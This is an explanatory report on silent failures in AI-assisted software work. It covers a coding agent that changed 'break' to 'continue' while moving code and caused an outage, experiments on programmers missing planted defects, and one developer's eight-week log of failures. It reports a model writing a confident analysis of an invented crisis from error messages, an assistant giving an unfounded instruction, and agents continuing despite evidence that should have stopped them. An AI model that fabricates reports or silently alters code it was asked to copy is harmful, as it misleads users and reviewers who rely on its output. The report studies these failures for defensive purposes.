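`continue` jumps back to the top of the loop before reaching the line at the bottom that advances `page`, so `page` keeps its old value and the program requests the same page again. Suppose a user has 250 projects, GitHub sends 100 at a time, and a problem with the user's account makes every request for page 2 fail.

| | With `break` | With `continue` |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 100 projects stored | 100 projects stored |
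| Page 2 | request fails, warning logged | request fails, warning logged |
| Next | the loop ends | the program asks for page 2 again, which fails again |
| Result | a list of 100 projects | no list, and a loop that never ends |

`continue` would have been right in many other loops. A program that emails a list of customers should skip a bad address and go on to the next one, and `continue` does that when the loop itself moves down the list. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the handler alone whether `continue` is wrong.

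The altered handler effectively retries without a limit or a pause. If GitHub fails for a moment, the second request succeeds and the user gets the full list, a better result than with `break`. The loop is endless only if the error persists, but it can also prolong the error. GitHub allows a logged-in program 5,000 requests an hour, according to go-github, and a loop making ten a second would use them up in just over eight minutes. GitHub would then refuse further requests, and each refusal would be a new error that triggers another retry.

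### From a stable deployment to one user's login

The new version looked stable when the company deployed it, but later the servers' processor use spiked and the site stopped working properly. The engineers first blamed database queries. This was wrong but reasonable, because slow queries are a common cause of spikes, and a spike doesn't show what a server is busy with. They then connected the problem to one user's login, which led them to the altered loop, and they reversed the change.

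The delay before the first spike makes sense if the loop ran when somebody logged in. For most users, GitHub would answer normally, so the program would never enter the handler and the old and new versions would behave identically. The fault would appear only for a user whose requests kept failing. A team watching a new release for its first hour would learn almost nothing about this handler unless such a user logged in.

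It also explains why the login was a better clue than the processor graph. The login separated the cases that failed from those that didn't, whereas the graph combined every user's work. The log should have helped too, since the handler would have written the same warning on every pass.

### Why the agent changed a word it was meant to copy

The company partly blames a misleading comment. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program, but a language model reads them along with the code. For instance, a note about carrying on after an error is compatible with `break`, because the program carries on after leaving the loop, but a model could easily take it as a reason to write `continue`.

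Experiments show that comments can mislead models in this way. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models could predict the output of short Python programs, then added comments that contradicted the code. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on average. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and the larger and newer ones generally lost less accuracy. The task also tested whether models understand code, which they shouldn't need to do when copying it.

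The agent moved the code by rewriting it. A programmer would cut and paste the block, so the text would arrive unchanged and any later edit would be deliberate. flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, a response by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer, reproduces the company's explanation that coding agents work by writing patches. To move a block, the agent writes one patch that deletes it from the old file and another that inserts it in the new one. It has to produce the whole inserted text again, word by word, and any word can come out differently.

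Like Sketch, the coding tool Cursor regenerated code when asked to move it, according to a user's September 2025 complaint on the Cursor forum, *Agent and model consistently misunderstand concept of "moving" code/files*. The user said the new version was never the same as the original.

Even a very low error rate is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an agent gets one word in 100,000 wrong, a figure invented for illustration, and moves blocks of 2,000 words. Each move has about a 2% chance of an error, so a reviewer who checks a few and finds no mistakes will reasonably conclude that the agent copies well. But over 50 moves, the chance of at least one error is 63%.

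Nobody seems to have measured how often models alter code when they move it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work. Each model made a substantial edit, then reversed it, and repeated this until it had made 20 edits, so a perfect model would have returned the original document. The three best models damaged about 25% of the content on average. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it. But a model passed if it scored at least 98%, so a file of several thousand words with one wrong word might well pass.

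Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeTaste* that agents perform well on large refactorings when the instructions are detailed, but *RefactorAssist* (2026) reports that AI refactorings of ten Java projects often changed the code's behaviour and made its tests fail. Both studies rely heavily on the projects' own tests, so they could miss a changed word in a handler that no test runs.

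### A clipboard for the agent

As a remedy, the company gave Sketch a clipboard. NewReleases' *github boldsoftware/sketch v0.0.28* lists the clipboard among the changes to the agent's patch tool, which edits files. Sketch has since evolved into another agent, Shelley, and the source code of Shelley's patch tool, *package claudetool*, shows how the clipboard works.

To cut a block, the agent sends the block's text and the name of a clipboard. If the text appears exactly once in the file, the tool removes it and keeps a copy. To paste, the agent gives the clipboard's name and the new location, and the tool inserts the stored text, ignoring any replacement text from the agent. The tool can also adjust the indentation, which often has to change when code moves.

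The agent still has to type out the block once, to identify it. But if it types `continue` where the file has `break`, the tool finds no match and returns an error, and nothing moves. A copying mistake that used to end up in the new file becomes a visible failure at the time of the move. The tool does forgive some differences in spacing, and it then normally stores the file's own text instead of the agent's. (One of its recovery methods is an exception and keeps what the agent typed.)

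The instructions tell the agent to "always use clipboards" for moving or copying code, even if it intends to edit the code afterwards, but it can still delete a block and write a new one. The tool also has a simplified version for weaker models that omits the clipboard, though these models may be the most likely to make copying mistakes. Laban and colleagues' results suggest that offering a tool is not always enough. When they gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models mostly kept writing out whole files, and their scores fell by six points on average.

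Copying code exactly doesn't guarantee that it will do the same thing in its new place, either. In the discussion of a proposal to require explicit labels on `break` and `continue` in the programming language Go, a Google programmer described a mistake that people made long before coding agents existed. In Go, `break` leaves the innermost loop or `switch`, a construct for choosing between several cases. If someone rewrites a chain of `if` tests inside a loop as a `switch` and copies a `break` into it unchanged, the `break` ends only the `switch`, and the loop keeps running. The programmer called this an easy bug to miss in review.

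### One altered line among hundreds

A person at the company reviewed the refactoring and did not notice the new word. Reviewers usually work from a diff, which shows deleted lines in red and added lines in green. A diff compares files line by line and does not show that code has moved. Brito and Valente (2021), in *RAID*, point out that a function moved to another file appears as deletions in one place and additions in another, possibly far apart. If a block has 400 lines, the reviewer sees 400 red lines and 400 green ones, and has to compare each line with its counterpart in the other file to find the one pair that differs.

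The company complained that Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, can detect when a whole file has moved and changed but not when a block within a file has. The complaint is only partly fair, because Schöler's *Git diff* describes a setting called "dimmed-zebra" that dims lines that have moved without changing and highlights those that have changed. With it, the `continue` line would probably have stood out. But the colouring is off by default, according to the documentation for Git's *diff* command, and turning it on in a programmer's terminal doesn't change what a colleague sees when reviewing the code on a website.

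Better displays have started to appear there too. Brito and Valente built a browser add-on that labels moved code. Eight professional developers used it for three months, and it reduced the number of lines they had to review. CodeRabbit's *The diff says 1,400 lines. The change is six* (2026) announces a commercial version, which shows a moved block as moved and highlights individual changed words. Neither source shows that reviewers catch more errors this way, but a programmer would find an isolated change from `break` to `continue` hard to miss.

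### Whose mistake was it?

Ottenheimer thinks the company fixed the wrong thing, and compares the clipboard to cutting every speed limit to 5 mph after a car accident. In his view, the AI reasonably interpreted an ambiguous instruction, and the failure was that people reviewed, merged and deployed the result without anyone taking responsibility for it. He wants a named person to vouch for every AI-written change, and closer review for changes to logic and error handling than for formatting.

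The comparison doesn't fit the tool, because the clipboard leaves the agent free to edit a block after pasting it and makes such edits easier to recognise as deliberate. Closer review of error handling is a good idea, but a reviewer has to know that a change affects error handling. This change looked like moved code, which most teams would put in the category for lighter review. Naming a responsible person would help if nobody had felt responsible, but the account gives no sign of that. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, is more pessimistic than either side. He calls the outage a failure of "processing integrity", meaning that a system altered something it should have handled faithfully, and says people can patch this exact failure but the larger problem is much harder.

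There is little evidence that the reviewer missed the word because of automation bias. The company does not say that the reviewer read the change less carefully because an AI had written it. According to the account, this kind of error occurred before language models existed, and a tired reviewer could miss one word in 400 lines no matter who wrote them. Showing automation bias would require comparing how reviewers treat the same change with and without the AI's name on it.

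The reviewer may have trusted the moved code because they assumed it had been cut and pasted, rather than because they trusted AI. When people move code this way, a reviewer can safely skim it, since the text almost certainly hasn't changed. The habit saves time, and years of experience support it. But skimming isn't safe when the author retypes every line, as the agent may have done, and the diff doesn't show which method the author used.

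The outage also differs from the silent failures in the earlier cases. The shop's dashboard showed "connected" while orders disappeared, but at sketch.dev the site faltered, and the engineers knew within hours that something was wrong, though not what had caused it. If the loop did collect a list, the original handler's failure was harder to notice than the AI version's. With `break`, the user in the example gets 100 projects out of 250, and the only sign that the list is incomplete is a line in a log. The AI's version did far more damage, but the outage led someone to examine the handler.

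## An experiment on programmers checking an AI agent's code

The missed word at sketch.dev is a single case, so it does not show how often people miss faults in AI-written code. To measure that, researchers have to plant faults and count how many people find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 programmers.

Each programmer did six short Python tasks. They had to use a coding agent, which wrote a single function straight into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. Before handing in a task, they had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

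The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Programmers readily spotted the visible failures, though they had little choice, because they could not move on until the checks passed. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%).

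### One character out of place

One task was to merge overlapping bookings for the same room. A minimal function with the planted defect looks like this:

```python
def merge_slots(slots):       # (start, end) pairs, in order of start
    merged = [slots[0]]
    for next_start, next_end in slots[1:]:
        current_start, current_end = merged[-1]
        if next_start <= current_end:          # should be <
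            merged[-1] = (current_start, max(current_end, next_end))
        else:
            merged.append((next_start, next_end))
    return merged
```

With either `<=` or `<`, the code merges classes that overlap and keeps apart classes with a gap between them. The results differ only when one class starts at the moment another ends. Classes at 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 should stay separate, but `<=` merges them into a single two-hour booking. Only 1 programmer in 12 fixed this. Many textbook functions for merging intervals join intervals that touch, so the faulty line may have looked familiar.

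The other defects were easier to find, but not equally so.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room bookings | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Class attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
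| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Member bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

With a range from 8% to 75%, the overall 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

### Confidence, time and skill

For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects (79%), programmers handed in the code with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 that it met every requirement. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar pattern among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether something is true while the program runs, like a small health check. The programmers judged correct AI-written assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with similar confidence in both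 cases.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers rated the thoroughness of their own checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But they gave these ratings after each task, so finding the defect may have made them feel they had been more thorough.

The programmers also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect, against 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code and checking it again, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have led them to fix the other defects. Comparing the tasks doesn't suggest a simple benefit from time either. Programmers spent the least time on the member bills, where they did best, and over two minutes longer on the room bookings, where they did worst.

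More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is plausible, because handing work to an agent gives people practice at delegating, and they can't learn from silent defects they don't notice.

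The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart rate with a watch. Neither reliably showed who was about to miss a defect.

### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each programmer did on each silent-defect task. Their counts show where the 43 failures occurred.

| What the programmer did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
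| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, programmers went beyond the compulsory checks, so few simply accepted the agent's work. But the largest group checked in a way that was unlikely to find anything. Some asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for, which is like asking a colleague who is reading the same dashboard.

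In the billing task, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose the ignored refund. A programmer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total wasn't zero. Most of the difficulty was in deciding what to test, since programmers fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases once they had produced evidence like this.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone how their solutions had done. In the second round, programmers fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks (about 92% and 91%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One programmer said the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have contributed, because nobody did the second round without seeing the results of the first.

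### After a visible failure

The order of the tasks seemed to matter too. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, programmers fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for how hard each task was. They suggest that a visible failure makes people check more closely, and that a single success may undo this effect.

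But programmers who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 39%. If their alertness had merely worn off, the group with a correct task in between should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure leaves people less careful than they were at the start. It is at least as likely that the result is partly chance, since the 11 attempts came from only six people. The researchers call it suggestive. (Their counts also disagree slightly. The overall rate they give for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14 successes, but the two groups add up to 13.)

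### Trusting the agent or trusting the checks

Everyone in the experiment knew that an agent had written the code. Without a comparison group that believed a colleague had written the same code, the experiment can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of finding a fault in someone else's work.

Two other experiments varied who appeared to have written the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in human-written Python from two open-source projects and labelled some passages as AI-generated. Thirty-two practitioners reviewed the code while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They scanned the labelled passages as thoroughly as the unlabelled ones and looked at them for longer, by up to 60% for complex code. The study did not measure how many faults they found.

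In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment from *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as either human or AI. They report that the label had no statistically supported effect, but that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

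Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. People don't always review code the way they say they do, and the survey asked about human and AI authors side by side, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast the two. Still, none of this evidence suggests that reviewers are less careful when they see that an AI wrote the code.

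But Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment included automatic checks as well as the agent. A programmer who stops looking because the checks passed is relying on them, whoever wrote the code. One participant said that when both the tests and the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." That is automation bias, even if the same person would have trusted a colleague's code just as much. It can't explain every miss, since programmers often looked further and still didn't find the defect.

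A further experiment could test whether programmers trust the agent too much, the automatic checks too much, or both. Researchers could show half the programmers the same code under a colleague's name, and hide the passing checks from half of each group. Missing more defects under the agent's name would indicate too much trust in the agent, and missing more after seeing the checks pass would indicate too much trust in the checks.

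### When defects are rarer

The 39% is a poor estimate of how many silent defects reviewers catch at work. Two thirds of the tasks in the experiment started with defective code, and half of those defects were silent. Faults at work are rarer, since few teams would keep an agent that failed so often, and the flight-simulator studies suggest that people are worse at catching rare failures. Real pull requests are also often much larger than one function. But engineers usually know their own system and have more reason to care about it than the participants had to care about the tasks, which one participant said felt low-stakes.

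Confidence also means something different when defects are rare. Suppose one change in 50 has a silent defect and a reviewer handles 20 changes a week.

| | Reviewer catches 39% | Reviewer catches none |
|---|---|---|
| Approved changes with a silent defect | 1.2% | 2% |
| Time between such approvals | about 4 weeks | 2½ weeks |
| Approved changes without one | 98.8% | 98% |

Either reviewer would be right to feel confident about almost every change. A long run of successful approvals is therefore weak evidence of how well someone reviews, particularly if the defects they approve go unnoticed.

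### Twice the changes, the same share of reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

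The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. This is reasonable evidence that obvious breakages did not surge, but much weaker evidence about silent failures.

For a faulty change to become a revert, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. The `continue` at sketch.dev went through all three steps because the site faltered. A handler that swallows an exception may never reach the first. These invented figures show how a flat revert rate could hide a growing problem:

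| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Obvious failures, all reverted | 20 | 40 |
| Silent failures, none noticed | 10 | 60 |
| Share of changes reverted | 2% | 2% |
| Share with a silent failure | 1% | 3% |

The company's data neither show nor rule out a pattern like this. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. They also checked whether developers opened a bug fix within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change, and found that developers were no more likely to do this than to open a new feature. This check could reveal faults that surface quickly, but probably not those in code that seldom runs, such as a fallback.

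One of their estimates suggests the opposite. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or fixing new bugs that AI had introduced. The researchers had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell which.

The effect on review is clearer. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

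| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did not check AI-written changes less closely than other changes. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers apparently looked at a smaller share of all code because there was so much more of it. This agrees with the labelling experiments and suggests that workload has done more to weaken review than trust in AI has.

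### What reviewers leave on record

Data from public projects are broader but include only what people write down. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had any visible human participation.

Human pull requests got about as little visible attention as the agents' did. In projects with both kinds, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix something, compared with under 2% on human ones. A missing comment also doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting.

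Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected by hand 364 merged agent pull requests, each with at least one human comment. In 79% they saw no sign that a reviewer had prompted a revision or changed the code. This was true of 165 of 167 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex but only 11 of 49 by GitHub's Copilot. The two agents may work in projects with different habits, so this doesn't show that people trust Codex more.

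Studies of how review is changing over time disagree. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell over the same months. Reviewers may have become complacent, much as people in the 1993 flight simulation watched a consistent program less well. The agents may also have improved, since better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they could not rule out improvement in the agents.

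Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In their sample, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. Both findings can be true, because more changes could get a review while the reviews become more lenient.

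Results also depend on whether researchers treat a developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it as an independent reviewer or as an author approving their own work. Agarwal and colleagues report that this choice determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined them was the developer who had invoked the agent. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, AI-assisted pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a review from a second person, but that gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor.

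Tests could partly make up for a missing reviewer. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) compared 1,454 agent pull requests with similar human ones from the same projects. They expected the agents to supply less evidence that their changes worked, but their tool's ratings showed the agents supplying more. However, the tool relied mostly on a language model's judgement, and its ratings matched those of human raters only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of evidence. Dautovi and Wu had set a minimum of 80%.

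Dautovi and Wu used a fixed rule instead of the model to judge one kind of evidence, whether a change to a program's logic came with a suitable test. By this rule, the difference between agents and people was no longer clear once they allowed for the size of the change, whether it included tests and whether it was linked to a reported issue. The rule accepts an existing test file with a matching name, even if the test never runs the changed lines. A new error handler could therefore count as tested even if no test ever made the operation fail.

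## Eight weeks of silent failures in a system built with an AI agent

A program can pass thousands of tests that never make an operation fail. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal-assistant system and in June 2026 published a study of 22 silent failures that occurred in it over eight weeks. The system had 4,286 unit tests, each covering a small piece of code, and 827 automated checks on its overall configuration. These tests and checks kept passing during most of the failures.

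The system has been running since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect research papers and other material, have language models summarise it, and send the results to a phone. Wu built the system using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a coding agent.

### A score of 98 out of 100

Wu had reason to distrust the tests before the study began. In a blog post of 7 April, Wu (2026) describes waking at 4:00 to a digest of papers that was due at 8:00. At the time, 610 tests were passing and the system scored 98 out of 100 for security. Wu then found 22 places where the system did not follow its documents or settings. For example, one setting limited the assistant to 12 tools, but the code that chose the tools never read it, so every request went out with 18. The security score was also weeks old and carried no date.

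The next day, when 692 tests were passing, a user mentioned that no paper notifications had arrived for three days. Three scheduled jobs had been starting without their settings, so they sent their messages to a placeholder phone number.

According to Wu, a language model had written the 610 tests. If the same model writes a program and its tests, a misunderstanding about how the program will run can end up in both. In a later incident, 12 tests used headings in a format that the live system never produced. All of them passed, while the live system produced three blocks of messages instead of four.

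### Checks that ran no code

Wu's response to the April failures was to write checks on the whole system. Each is a few lines of Python that raise an error if a rule doesn't hold, such as the limit of 12 tools. A checking program reads these lines from a file, runs them, and records a pass if no error occurs. Simplified, it looks like this:

```python
def run_check(check):
    code = check.get("code", "")   # no such field? use empty text
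    exec(code)                     # run the text as Python
    return "pass"                  # reached unless the code raised an error
```

In 67 of the checks, the Python code was stored under a different field name from the one the program read. The program therefore ran an empty string, which can't raise an error, and recorded a pass. The 67 made up about 8% of the system's checks at the end of the study.

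In the simplified version, the empty text is a harmful fallback. If the second line had been `check["code"]`, Python would have raised an error at the first missing field, and Wu would have found the mismatch the first time the program ran.

Wu says the empty checks passed for months, but they can't have done so for much more than two months, because Wu wrote the first checks of this kind on 7 April. Wu discovered the problem when a new check still passed after Wu deliberately broke the rule it covered.

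The results summary had a similar fault. It counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it could print "all invariants hold" (meaning every rule was satisfied) when some checks had not finished.

### A dead watchdog and three useless alarms

A watchdog is a program that raises an alarm when other programs stop working. Wu's watchdog stopped because of a platform quirk and stayed down for seven days. It sent no alerts that week, just as it would have if nothing were wrong, and no other program was checking that it was running. FirstEnergy's operators were in the same position in 2003 after their alarm program stalled. Wu has since made the watchdog raise an alarm when one of its own commands fails. It also updates a file as a heartbeat, and a separate job can check the file's age.

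The gateway, the program that passes messages between the user and the assistant, once failed completely for nine hours. Three alarms should have revealed this.

| Alarm | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Messages to the operator | A quiet-hours filter blocked both channels, including the one for emergencies |
| A program that checks whether the gateway is alive | It wrote a warning to a log and alerted nobody |
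| A script that restarts the gateway | It reported success without testing whether the gateway worked |

Even before the gateway stopped, all three alarms were almost certain to fail in a night-time outage. The filter would have blocked messages during any outage in quiet hours, and the other two alarms had permanent faults. The low odds of three independent alarms failing at once therefore did not apply, and adding a fourth without testing it might not have helped.

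### Sixty days of "normal"

The longest failure in the study concerned backups to an external disk. The computer refused each attempt with an error meaning "operation not permitted". Over several weeks, Wu and Claude considered six explanations:

- the format of the disk
- the ownership of the files
- the rules on who could open them
- another program using the disk
- a lock held by a snapshot (a saved copy of the disk's state)
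- a loose connection

All six were wrong. At one stage they repaired a real fault in the files' ownership, but the backups kept failing.

The answer was in the operating system's log. Apple's macOS blocks programs from some files unless the user grants them "Full Disk Access", and programs started by the scheduler don't have it by default. The same block had affected the diagnostic tools. When they tried to list open files or snapshots, they returned empty lists, which the diagnostic program recorded as "normal/empty".

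The tools would have returned an empty list whether there was nothing to find or they were denied access, so an empty list was not evidence that nothing was there. The study names tools for checking open files, access rules and snapshots, which correspond to three of the six explanations. Wu may therefore have rejected those three without evidence, although they did turn out to be wrong. The tools now record denied access as a separate result.

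Wu counts this as 60 days of silence, but for several of those weeks Wu and Claude knew the backups were failing and were looking for the cause. The figure measures how long it took to explain the failures, which was longer than it took to notice a problem.

### An invented crisis

In all these cases the failure produced either nothing or a false "pass". A language model can also turn an error into a convincing report, which Wu calls a fail-plausible failure. It happened in a nightly job that looks for common themes in about 290 notes:

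1. One note contained a malformed character, copied from a web page. The program crashed while writing a request to a language model, leaving the request incomplete.
2. The receiving program rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. Programs normally have separate output streams for results and for error messages. This one wrote its error messages to the results stream, so the next step stored them as if they were findings from the notes.
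4. A language model received the stored text, with instructions to find themes in it. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. Wu made several repairs, and the most important was three characters, `>&2`, which sends error messages to the error stream.

The model had the error messages in its input and wrote the article anyway. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents stop when they should, including in 1,637 runs where a tool broke, evidence conflicted or a new risk appeared partway through. The agents handled 62.6% of these runs correctly. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already received the evidence that should have stopped it. Filtering error messages out of a model's input is therefore safer than relying on the model to recognise them.

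Ordinary code can produce a convincing false report without a language model. A weekly review job in Wu's system had a fallback that sent leftover headings as if they were the review, and the job always recorded that a model had written it. The result looked good enough to pass as a real review for weeks.

In another incident, a system alert ended up in the assistant's chat history. When the user asked about something else, the assistant told them to give the scheduler Full Disk Access. The assistant had no basis for this instruction, but weeks later Wu found that missing access of this kind had blocked the backups. One correct guess could easily make a user trust the next invented instruction.

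### Five classes and three layers

Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how they happened.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Quirks of the platform | The fault that first stopped the watchdog |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | A language model left out a line, so every later field moved up by one and users saw a separator as a title |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of detail | A free quota ran out, but the alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
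| Invented content | The Hugging Face crisis |
| Missed operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | The backup failure |

The last class is the largest, with eight of the 22 incidents, and includes the failures that went unnoticed the longest. Four incidents involved invented content. Many of the failures therefore had little to do with badly written functions. For example, a new analysis job had complete, tested code but never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule.

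Wu also divides nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from seeing it. In one case, a batch tool added a line to eight scripts but left out the import the line needed. The missing import was the trigger, and the batch tool amplified it by repeating the mistake in all eight scripts. The concealer was a guard that caught the resulting error and skipped the new code, so the scripts appeared to work.

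Two days earlier, Wu had fixed the same omission in a single script, which removed one trigger but left the batch tool and the guard unchanged. Wu argues that a team can't eliminate every trigger, because there will always be another malformed character, but it can fix its amplifiers and concealers because it controls them. On this view, the `>&2` repair was more valuable than deleting the bad character because it also covers errors with other causes.

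This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wu reports that every failure that recurred had earlier received a fix that addressed only the trigger. But Wu and Claude classified the incidents afterwards, and knowing that a failure had recurred could have led them to judge the earlier fix too shallow. A fairer test would classify each fix when it is made, then track which failures recur.

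### What the scorecard measures

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how much the automated checks could have done.

| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 |
| Nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem | 12 |
| Later checks block at least half of the same kind of failure | 13 |

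The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because a fault that a check catches never becomes a silent failure and so never enters the study. If a system has 100 faults and its checks catch 85, a review of the 15 silent failures that remain will find that the checks prevented none of them. Wu acknowledges this selection effect for the unit tests, and it also applies to the other checks. By contrast, Bai and colleagues counted silent failures among all the runs they examined, so their figure is a rate.

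The finding that nobody had thought of 12 of the problems is more useful, because the way the problems were selected doesn't guarantee it. A check can also miss a problem it is meant to catch, as the 67 empty checks would have, but the problems in this system usually had no check.

The figure of 13 blocked classes depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the new checks. It has some support, since Wu recorded no repeats of any failure that had led to an automatic scan of all the code. But some of those scans had existed for only a few weeks, and new silent failures kept appearing in different forms at about the same rate.

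Wu reports that the silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote a note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, accidentally using a name that the system reserved. Any text in that file made the model reply with a code meaning that nothing needed attention, and the gateway removed that code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies. The nine-hour gateway outage is shorter than the 13-hour minimum, so Wu evidently didn't measure every incident in the same way.

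The reported maximum of 60 days is also too low. A study like this can include only failures that someone has found. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), an October follow-up, describes in a postscript a fault discovered on 28 September that had lasted about five months. Two jobs were sending notes to the system's knowledge base with options that the receiving program didn't support. The program threw away the content, saved the name of an option instead, printed "recorded" and reported success. It did this 327 times. The fault would have started in late April, so it was probably active for most of the original study.

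### Half an hour a week as a user

A person looking at the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures, typically after remarking that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not come. Wu made this kind of check a weekly 30-minute review, with no coding allowed. The reviewer considers whether there are too many alerts, whether messages arrive on time, how informative they are and how good the replies are.

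The 70% figure is approximate and comes from one system, and Wu warns that its operator may be unusually attentive. Wu also built the system and uses it daily, and so knows what should arrive and when. On most engineering teams, engineers see dashboards rather than the output customers receive, so they would have to learn what normal output looks like before a review could work as well.

People can also notice when something is missing. For the follow-up, Wu labelled 24 incidents by whether a program that reads the system's messages could have detected them. Three were clearly detectable, five were partly detectable, and the other 16 left no trace in the messages. If a person found about 15 of the original 22 incidents, and at most eight were partly visible in the messages, then at least seven of those discoveries came from some other clue, such as a report that never arrived.

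A weekly review will find a fault that is obvious in the output after three or four days on average, but it won't catch one that leaves the output looking normal. The 327 empty notes fed into the weekly review job and the nightly analysis for months, and Wu found them only when a count that should have been positive was zero.

### A language model as a monitor

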